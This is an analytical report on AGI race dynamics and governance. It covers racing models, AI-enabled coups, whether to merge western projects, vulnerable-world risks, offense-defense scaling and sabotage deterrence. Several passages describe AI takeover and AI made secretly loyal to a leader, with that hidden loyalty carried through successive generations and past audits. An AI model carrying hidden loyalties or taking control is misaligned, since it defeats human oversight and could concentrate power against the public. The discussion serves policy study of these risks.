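Much of the race could still be ahead when the first AGI arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first AGI would probably appear between these two milestones. In the model's main case, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress between them, which takes only about the last 3 of 18 months.

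Each lab in Gan's model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would hurt all the labs, so each lab considers only part of the danger it adds. With three labs, a racing lab will accept an extra month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as it would need to under a common rule.

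| Labs and incentives | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with arrival time half as important | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe for three racing labs is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The direction of the results is more useful than their size. After AGI, labs will still race to the extent that reaching the next stage first brings a lasting advantage. They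 will have less reason to race if customers can easily switch to a better model a few months later.

The benefit of slowing down also depends on what labs do with the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the usual case that a race would take time and resources away from safety research, and adds that it would make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on that research. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to align it. If researchers would learn little by waiting, a slower race would help less than Gan's main case suggests. In the model, labs have no reason to slow down if safety research produces no useful knowledge, even under a common rule.

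In the model, rules affect the risk more than the number of labs does. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule pace while the others don't, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 per cent to 57 per cent. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so labs would keep racing. Even if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 per cent to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent, partly because the labs would race faster.

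Gan finds that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the common-rule pace. Supporters of open AI might welcome this route to a slower race. In practice, though, labs keep some research private and release the rest late, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The four-month lag of today's open models would leave plenty of time for a race.

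Gan's model includes no danger after AI surpasses human scientists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a takeover could still happen long after the first AGI, for instance if the first systems were aligned well enough but later ones were not. Firms or states that keep competing would have to choose between speed and safety again with each new generation of systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a further reason to worry about having several systems in use at once. A race becomes more dangerous the more its loser can also cause a disaster, because each side's precautions then protect it less.

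### Adding alignment to the scores

In the running example, the coalition scores 70 and the rival firms 67 if alignment works, and both score 5 if AI systems take control. If the coalition builds one system with a 70 per cent chance of alignment, its expected score is 50.5. To match that, the rivals need about a 73 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover.

Now suppose that there are three rival firms. Each firm's system has a 70 per cent chance of alignment, or 60 per cent if continued racing makes the firms less careful. There is an even chance that the three systems share one fate or that they succeed and fail independently. These are all invented numbers, and they give the following chances of avoiding a takeover:

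| Aligned systems needed | Without continued racing | With continued racing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 84% | 77% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 74% | 62% |
| All 3 | 52% | 41% |

Racing changes whether the rivals or the coalition is safer only if people need two of the three rival systems to be aligned. If one is enough, the rivals are safer even if they race, and if all three are needed, the coalition is safer even if the rivals don't race.

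A coalition might also have to race against a country it left out. If that lowered its chance of alignment to 60 per cent, its score would fall to 44, and the rivals would need only a 63 per cent chance to match it. Racing rivals that need two aligned systems would then score almost the same as the coalition.

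## The risk that a small group of people seizes power

An AI system that reliably does what its controllers want will also help them take over a country if they want to. Successful alignment therefore does not remove this danger and could make it worse. The scores so far account for one firm or state overtaking the others, but not for a few people taking over a firm or state from within.

### Why rulers might stop needing people

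Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse their orders. Even dictators need the support of the army, and soldiers have often refused to join coups. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency.

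Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AGI could end this dependence by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies. Each would work about five times as many hours as an American employee, so together they would do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. The range is too wide to be a forecast, but even the low end would give one chief executive a workforce equal to a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million full-time researchers.

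A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and a few battalions have often been enough when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

The simplest route is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Suppose an army facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry. The supplier trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. The robots could later make a coup possible, even if nobody was planning one when the army bought them. The right rule for resolving such conflicts is also hard to write, because two authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and someone could give the robots false information about what has happened.

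An AI system's loyalty can also be hidden. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next, until a system that had passed every test was running an army's drones. Current AI systems can't do this well. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden goal, while a team that could only question the model didn't. Auditors therefore need that access, and even then they might fail if the project's AI is much more capable than their own.

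A small group could also have exclusive access to the strongest systems. It could use them to hack an army's robots, build weapons in secret or plan a political campaign to dismantle the checks on a president. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that AI software will advance by three years' worth of recent progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four months today, so the same lag could then leave them three years' worth of progress behind, and three years is the time that separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

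Access to the best model could also narrow within a project. Once AI does the research, most employees no longer need that model, and managers can cite safety as a reason to withhold it. Precautions against misuse can therefore make it easier for a small group to seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors, several branches of government and public AI safety institutes, so that no person or group has sole access.

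This risk overlaps with the risk of AI takeover. A coup leader who relied on misaligned AI might seize power and then lose it to the AI. Adding the two risks together would count that case twice.

### One western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought, compares a single project with several competing ones. They mostly use "western" to mean American.

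| | Likely effect of merging into one project | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between western developers | Less | Regulation could also slow several projects, and firms compete on safety as well as speed |
| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | Pooled chips could lengthen the US lead, but China might merge its projects too |
| Concentration of power | More | It depends on the project's design, and on how concentrated power would become anyway |
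| Information security | Unclear | There are fewer systems to protect, but the project is a more attractive target |

A longer American lead could reduce racing with China, because the US would have time to pause at the most dangerous stage. If merging US projects speeds up the US by six months and China by three, the US gains three months, but it loses them if the merged project is more bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause.

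Having more projects adds some security weak points, such as separate computer systems, but others, such as the number of employees who could leak, depend on the projects' total size. A single project could use the government's best protection, but it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, especially from China, which has the skill and the motive. Merging the projects is therefore more likely to keep the model weights from terrorists than from China.

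Merging AGI projects more clearly raises the risk that a small group seizes power. A merger removes competitors who have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It also leaves outsiders with worse AI, because the merged project no longer has to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals.

Hadshar and Davidson call the answer very unclear but lean against merging projects, because they think regulation and government help with security could bring many of the benefits without concentrating power. They list several ways they could be wrong, such as governments being unable to secure more than one project or to regulate a race between firms. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and say they haven't modelled the trade-off. In the running example, the coalition has a 30 per cent chance of alignment failure. An analyst who accepts a figure that high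 has more reason to favour merging if it makes alignment more likely.

Some supporters of a single project say that a merger is coming anyway, so people should concentrate on designing it well, but Hadshar and Davidson aren't convinced. High training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for two. Governments can control firms through contracts without merging them. They could also stop the leading firm from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best model.

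### What a dominant project does to its leaders

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that an AI project that gains enough power to take over the world wrongs the people who never agreed to it, even if it treats them well. He compares this to slavery, which is wrong even under a kind master. He made the essay one-sided on purpose and grants that a single project might be unavoidable, or the best option there is.

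Cotton-Barratt also has a hypothesis about how power corrupts, which he says he worked out partly by reasoning and partly by asking language models about the main theories. Most people have some selfish motives, but others reward them for behaving well and punish them for behaving badly. Because motives are hard to hide completely, this pressure gradually changes what people want. A leader who needs nobody escapes the pressure and hears less criticism. Such a leader may also have won the position by being more ruthless than competitors, and then has a reason to put off sharing power, since keeping it leaves all options open.

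With three projects instead of one, each would have to win customers, and if one behaved badly, the other two could punish it. Cotton-Barratt thinks this would remove much of the danger. He also prefers a coalition of countries to a single firm or country, provided citizens consent, which would be hard to arrange if AI were advancing quickly.

### When having several projects is not enough

Three projects might collude. If they agreed to keep their best systems to themselves and not to report one another, the rest of the world would face a single bloc. A project that broke the agreement could gain customers and public trust, but it might still prefer to keep the agreement if doing so would give it a third of the power over a country.

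A government could also take over all the projects in its territory. It might use emergency powers, or require every firm to train its models to obey the president. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a president has limited attention, so several projects would be less closely tied to the government than one would. Several projects would be harder for the president to supervise day to day, but a single order could apply to all of them just as easily. Projects in different countries give better protection against such a takeover.

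Supporters of a single project reply that it can have checks of its own. Besides a board with legal powers, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. Staff could object through a representative who keeps their names secret, and another division would plan for emergencies, including a power grab inside the project. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a US intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a system could alert the president to a danger, but it wouldn't help if the president was the one seizing power.

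### Who would enforce the checks

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a single project from ignoring the checks on it once it became very powerful, and they haven't seen a convincing plan. A court order works because officials and police carry it out. If AI systems do those jobs, the order works only if their developers trained them to obey courts and nobody has retrained them since.

Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful, for three reasons. A government can't change the terms of service of the AI it buys without the supplier's consent. Other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. And many leaders would seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could remove them. The point about contracts is the weakest, because a government that has its own copy of the weights may no longer need the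 supplier. The point about opportunity is more convincing because it doesn't depend on anyone defeating the leader later.

Several technical measures would make secret tampering harder. A project can divide the training between teams, so that nobody controls every stage, and have several people review the code. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. None of these measures stops a leader who openly orders the retraining and has the guards' support.

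A coalition has an advantage over a national project against this risk, because if a small group takes over one member, the others still have their own armies and courts. In Forethought's proposal, six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights. If each founder had an independent 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of falling under a small group's control, the chance of at least six doing so would be about 1 in 16,000. The more likely danger is that the strongest member gets AGI without the others' agreement, perhaps by training a new system alone. If that had a 30 per cent chance of working (also invented), the chance that a small group would seize power in that country and control AGI would be 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the country had its own project.

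One discouraging precedent for such a veto is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Davidson and colleagues suggest as a model for sharing decisions between countries. It set up a joint committee of the US, Britain and Canada to oversee the development of nuclear weapons, and the US promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without British consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation, and by January 1948, when Britain gave up its right of consent, the US could build bombs without British help.

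### The American nuclear monopoly

The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The US didn't use this lead to conquer or forcibly disarm its rivals. In 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the US and its allies flew in food and coal.

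This shows that a country with a decisive weapon may hold back, but AGI could remove several of the reasons for doing so. The US had only a few dozen bombs in 1948. Occupying the Soviet Union would have taken millions of soldiers, and most of the wartime army had gone home. President Truman also needed money from Congress and faced an election that year. A leader with a loyal AI workforce might not need recruits or votes. The monopoly also belonged to a state, and no small group could have used it to rule the US itself, because atomic bombs are of little use for governing cities.

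### What research on coups finds

Rulers who fear their own army often create a rival force outside its command, such as a presidential guard or an armed police force. The political scientist Erica De Bruin compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that coups against rulers who divide their forces in this way are less likely to succeed. But creating a rival force can cause resentment that provokes new attempts, and failed attempts are more likely to turn into civil war.

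Suppose that when a country's armed forces are united, soldiers attempt a coup in 2 per cent of years and half the attempts succeed. When the forces are divided, soldiers attempt a coup in 3 per cent of years and a quarter of the attempts succeed. Dividing the forces then lowers the annual chance of a successful coup from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, but raises the chance of a failed one from 1 per cent to 2.25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how divided forces can protect a government and still make a country more violent.

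De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that dividing a country's armed forces helps prevent coups mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, members of a rival force expect a new regime to demote or disband them. AI systems have no careers to protect unless someone trains them to act as if they did. Two suppliers of military AI therefore provide no counterweight to a president attempting a coup if both train their systems to obey the president. They would provide one if the people who control one supplier would lose from the coup and could order its systems to resist.

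The timing of these measures matters too. De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new rival force, though The Strategy Bridge notes that she couldn't rule out that rulers create such forces when they already expect a coup. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also treats timing as essential, because an army may retaliate against a ruler who divides it. A government that tried to break up a dominant AI project late could face similar retaliation, so it would be safer to keep several projects from the start.

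These findings apply only partly to AGI. De Bruin studied ordinary military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the US. Her research doesn't cover presidents who use loyal officials, or loyal AI, to stay in office.

### A checklist for any proposed arrangement

An analyst can judge an arrangement by asking who can see what the project does, who can refuse to take part and who can replace its leaders. These powers count only if they would still work after AI had replaced the project's staff and its leaders had decided to stay in charge.

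| | National project | Coalition with shared keys | Rival firms in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see? | Legislators and auditors | The same, in every member state | Auditors, customers and competitors who test the products |
| Who can refuse? | Staff and soldiers | Founders who hold the keys | Other firms, and governments that buy AI |
| Who can replace the leaders? | The president or the legislature | Member states, by vote | Boards, shareholders and courts |
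| What has to stay true after automation? | Courts and legislators control some force that the project doesn't | No member can build a replacement alone | No firm pulls far ahead, and no government controls them all |

To see what a project is doing, overseers such as legislators need experts and another supplier's AI, as well as a right to receive reports. If they rely on the project's own AI to check its systems, they could miss a hidden loyalty.

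The power to refuse is the most vulnerable to automation. A thousand engineers who could walk out are a strong check on a project today, but they will be no check once it can run without them. A foreign supplier of chipmaking equipment remains a check for longer, until the project can make its own equipment.

Rules on replacing leaders can hinder a seizure of power or help one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature should approve appointments to the top positions and removals from them. This would stop a president from dismissing a director who refused an illegal order, but it would also make it slower to remove a director who was planning a coup. One solution is to let a court or a second official suspend the director at once while the legislature decides.

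### Adding seizures of power to the scores

If alignment works, the coalition in the running example scores 70 and the three rival firms score 67. Suppose a world ruled by a small group scores 20, and each of the three firms has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of such a group. The chance that at least one does is then 27 per cent. The three-firm score stays at 67 if the other firms always contain a captured firm, and drops to about 54 if they never do.

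| Chance that a small group takes over the coalition | Coalition's score | How often the rivals must contain a seizure to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 68.5 | They can't match it |
| 10% | 65 | 84% |
| 20% | 60 | 45% |

More firms mean more opportunities for someone to seize one, so rival firms do well only if they can contain a seizure. If all three firms are in one country and its president has a 10 per cent chance of seizing them all at once, no rival would be left to contain that seizure. The three firms would then score at most about 62, even if they always stopped a seizure that began inside one of them.

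## The risk of misuse by many actors and of war between a few

Someone who seizes an AI company wants to use its systems to rule. Other people might use AGI only to destroy, and the more people have it, the more likely it is that one of them will. Limiting AGI to a few actors makes such people easier to stop, but those actors could go to war with one another. Counting only one of these dangers will bias a comparison towards whichever number of holders avoids it.

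### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be uninvented.

Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned the research, but others would have rediscovered the method, and nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce.

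His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
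- People and states have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

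A weapon can be a black ball because it is very easy to use or because it is very destructive. If a year's work by five semi-skilled people produced one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. But Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years if the same work produces a disease that kills billions after a single release.

Bostrom sees no general protection against such weapons except policing that almost never fails. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings as they arrive, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The system would have to be in place before the dangerous discovery, because there might be only hours or days of warning. It would also have to cover every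 country, so he thinks the world would also need strong global governance.

Critics often read Bostrom's argument as a recommendation of mass surveillance. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that Bostrom calls it necessary only if a technology exists that could kill billions with a single malicious use. Bostrom also warns that surveillance would help despots, and he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. His argument strengthens the worry that, if many actors hold AGI, whoever enforces common rules on them could become a singleton.

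### One chance in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of N holders of AGI has an independent chance p, say one in a million, of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N.

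| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A holder here is someone who can use AGI without anyone else being able to deny them access. This includes a person with a copy of the weights and enough hardware, but not a customer of a closed service.

The formula also assumes that the holders' risks are independent, although they all depend on what the same technology makes possible. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI makes such attacks possible. If it does, each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is two in a million, and if it doesn't, the chance is zero. The average is still one in a million, but with 10 million holders the yearly chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent instead of almost 100. With 10,000 holders it stays at 1 per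 cent. Imitation raises the risk instead, since one successful attack could give other people the idea.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. Suppose it could take anywhere from 1 to 100,000 attackers, with each of the five orders of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of attackers is a reduction of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it would make a difference in about 6 per cent of cases. The same reasoning suggests that halving the number of AGI holders would reduce the risk of misuse only slightly, but that cutting it from 10 million to 10 could reduce the risk a great deal.

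The table also keeps defences fixed. With 10 million holders, defences that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would still leave a yearly risk of about 10 per cent. They would have to stop 99.99 per cent to cut that risk to 0.1 per cent.

If defences keep improving, the date of release matters as much as the number of holders. Suppose a million people hold AGI, and each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe starts at one in a million and halves every year as defences improve. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so the chance of at least one is 86 per cent. If those people received AGI three years later, and defences improved at the same rate in the meantime, the chance would be 22 per cent. But if defences improve only in response to attacks, the delay doesn't reduce the risk.

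An analyst who cares about the long run should also ask how many of these catastrophes would do permanent damage. An attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors might rebuild within a century or two.

### When more investment helps the defender

AGI will give both attackers and defenders more resources. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides invest more, the increase can favour attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high ones.

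Their software example shows why. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
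|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker has little left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for land invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the front but large ones can cover all of it.

They give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

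- An attack on a fully defended point fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but one breach is enough for some success.

Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and interfere with each other. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and stops 80 per cent of them. Then 2 missiles out of ten reach the ship, and 20 out of a hundred, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

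Some people expect defence to keep up with attack because deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths don't measure the balance between the two, because they could be low even when attack is easy, for instance if weak states give in without fighting.

### If everyone has a cyber-security superintelligence

Zuckerberg makes the strongest claim for wide access in his essay for Meta. He argues that if only one person had a cyber-security superintelligence, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would be more secure than they are today.

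The software model partly supports him. He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers. If the defender finds nine of ten flaws and the attacker finds three, the attacker can expect only 0.3 usable flaws on average. Equal access to the same AI could help defenders further, because both sides would tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe note favours the defender.

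But in the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind the best closed AI models in hacking ability, so defenders with early access to a closed model have roughly that long before anyone can download an equally capable one. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a million machines. The owners of 900,000 machines install the fix within a week, and the owners of the other 100,000 take a year. When an open model finds the same flaw six months later, those 100,000 machines will be exposed for another six months. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers may never get a fix.

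Defenders cannot count on a lead of exactly six months, because the lag varies with the task. AISI's simulated attack on a company network is weak evidence of how well a model would do against a real company whose staff were watching for intruders.

Zuckerberg accepts that the transition needs help, and proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before release. This would give defenders a head start, so his plan relies on unequal access for a time. He is reluctant to make the head start longer because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals pull ahead.

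As evidence, he cites the AI platform Hugging Face, which used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. This shows that open models can help defenders, but one case cannot show whether they help attackers more. He also expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Proving that programs meet their specifications would remove many flaws, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into handing over a password. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks to later work.

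Zuckerberg's claim is therefore plausible for the distant future but doubtful for the first years. In those years, the number of machines that remain exposed depends more on how fast people install fixes than on how fast AI finds flaws.

### Why biology is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe also leave attacks with pathogens for later work, but their four conditions suggest where biology might differ from software. A vaccine can protect against a known disease, but to cover every possible disease, the defender would need a vaccine for each, or defences such as filtered air that work against many at once. A single gap also does more damage than in most computer systems, because an infected person infects others.

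AI might design a vaccine in days, but factories still have to make it and nurses have to inject it. Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease and the total doubles every week. After 100 days, about 2 million people will have had it. If clean air, masks and early detection lengthened the doubling time to three weeks, the figure would be about 2,700. These physical defences allow time to make and deliver a vaccine, but giving everyone a better AI model doesn't put them in place.

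Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about cybersecurity. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major disaster, perhaps because making them is less profitable than hacking. He wants AI labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, governments to control physical materials, and regulators to approve treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful examples emerged.

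Bostrom's argument challenges that last step, since the first harmful example could be the catastrophe. The terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons, so money is not the only motive. Such groups were held back partly by a lack of skill, which AGI could supply. Bostrom and Zuckerberg nevertheless agree on physical controls. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

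AI's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is harder to test than its ability to hack. An institute can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, but it cannot let anyone make and release a pathogen. It has to rely on written questions, planning tasks and harmless laboratory work, which are better at measuring what a model knows than whether a beginner could carry out its instructions.

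An average over all threats would hide this difference. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Buterin said that areas where defence is strong can make up for areas where attack is strong. A forum reader asked how strength in cyber defence would make up for biological attack. It mostly wouldn't, so an analyst should estimate the two risks separately.

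### Why a few powers might fight

If only a few states hold AGI, a rare murderous individual matters much less. The danger is that ordinary leaders might have good reasons to attack. Bostrom gives the example of the Cold War. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear strike, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have had to fear a first strike by the other. AGI might make that kind of tracking possible.

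Even so, both sides could usually do better with a deal. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as war would. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such deals exist under very broad conditions, but that secrecy and promises nobody can trust may keep states from reaching them. The same could happen with rival AI systems.

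Secrecy contributed to the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan knew more about both armies. Sharing that knowledge might have led Russia to offer better terms, but it would have given away part of Japan's military advantage. Simple warnings don't solve the problem. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders expected Russia to bluster and discounted the warning.

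AGI projects would make this problem worse if they kept their best systems secret, because a state might then discover a rival's strength only when it was too late to respond. In three case studies, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera found that perceived shifts in the balance between attack and defence affect the risk of war even more than actual ones. A false rumour of a breakthrough could therefore make war more likely.

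War can also start because a state can't commit itself to a deal, and Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause this problem. Suppose two states divide 100 in each of two years, and the winner of a war this year would take everything in both years. State A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10, or 110, to A. By next year B will have AGI, and A's chance of winning will have fallen to 10 per cent. A war would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10, or nothing, to A, so B would have no reason to give A anything that year, whatever it promises now. The most B can offer is therefore this year's 100, which is less than the 110 A expects from attacking now.

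Both would prefer a deal in which B gives A 100 this year and 10 next year. B would keep 90, compared with the 70 it could expect from war. But once B has AGI, nobody can make it hand over the last 10. If A's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, a war next year would still be worth 30 to A, so B would have to offer A that much. B could then avoid war by giving A 80 this year and 30 next year. An intelligence explosion could therefore be more dangerous than a slow change of the same size, because power would shift faster.

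Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the argument to AGI. States that expect AGI to bring decisive power are more likely to attack a rival's project if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them. This could happen even if they are wrong about the power AGI would bring.

Better defences don't always help. The forum post *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* points out that defensive technologies such as anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilising, though it partly exempts biotechnology. A state risks less by striking first if it can shoot down most of the enemy missiles that survive the strike. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm, finds that states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and the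 wars that break out are large. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less costly, though even a short AGI war could still be very harmful if the winner could rule for ever.

The risk of war also depends on the number of powers. Two powers make one pair that could fight, five make ten pairs, and ten make 45. If each pair had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be about 0.2, 2 and 9 per cent respectively. With ten powers, each would hold less of the world's strength, so a war between two of them might be smaller unless alliances drew in others.

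### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described how mutual assured AI malfunction would work. A state could spy on a rival's project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply with software or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The threat is credible because large data centres are hard to hide and protect. The three wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

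The theory suggests a less destructive response to the commitment problem. State A in the example could disable B's project instead of starting a war, and both states would know that A had this option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also think that carefully designed deterrence might be a workable alternative to it, alongside cooperation.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one respect. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the sabotage theory, a state has to act before the harm occurs, based on what its spies report about a training run. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and intelligence services detect 90 per cent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. About 73 per cent of alarms would then be false, and acting on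 one could mean attacking a nuclear-armed state that had made no such bid.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would work for long. Nobody has defined which training run would trigger it. A project could gain more from better algorithms than from new buildings, and bombing wouldn't destroy algorithms that researchers had already copied. A state that fears sabotage might spread its work over many secret sites, which would make spying and negotiation harder. If AI progress became very fast, a project might complete the decisive step before spies noticed.

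Sabotage at best restrains a few large projects. It does nothing about misuse by people who already have capable weights on their own machines.

### Could AI make promises credible?

On Fearon's account, to make war less likely, AI would have to give states a way to show each other the facts without revealing secrets, and a way to make commitments that will still bind them after power has shifted.

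AI could help two states check that both are keeping to agreed limits. They could give an AI inspector access to their data centres, let it report only whether each had complied, and then erase it. Each state could still fear that the other had trained the inspector to overlook violations, so they would have to build and test it jointly.

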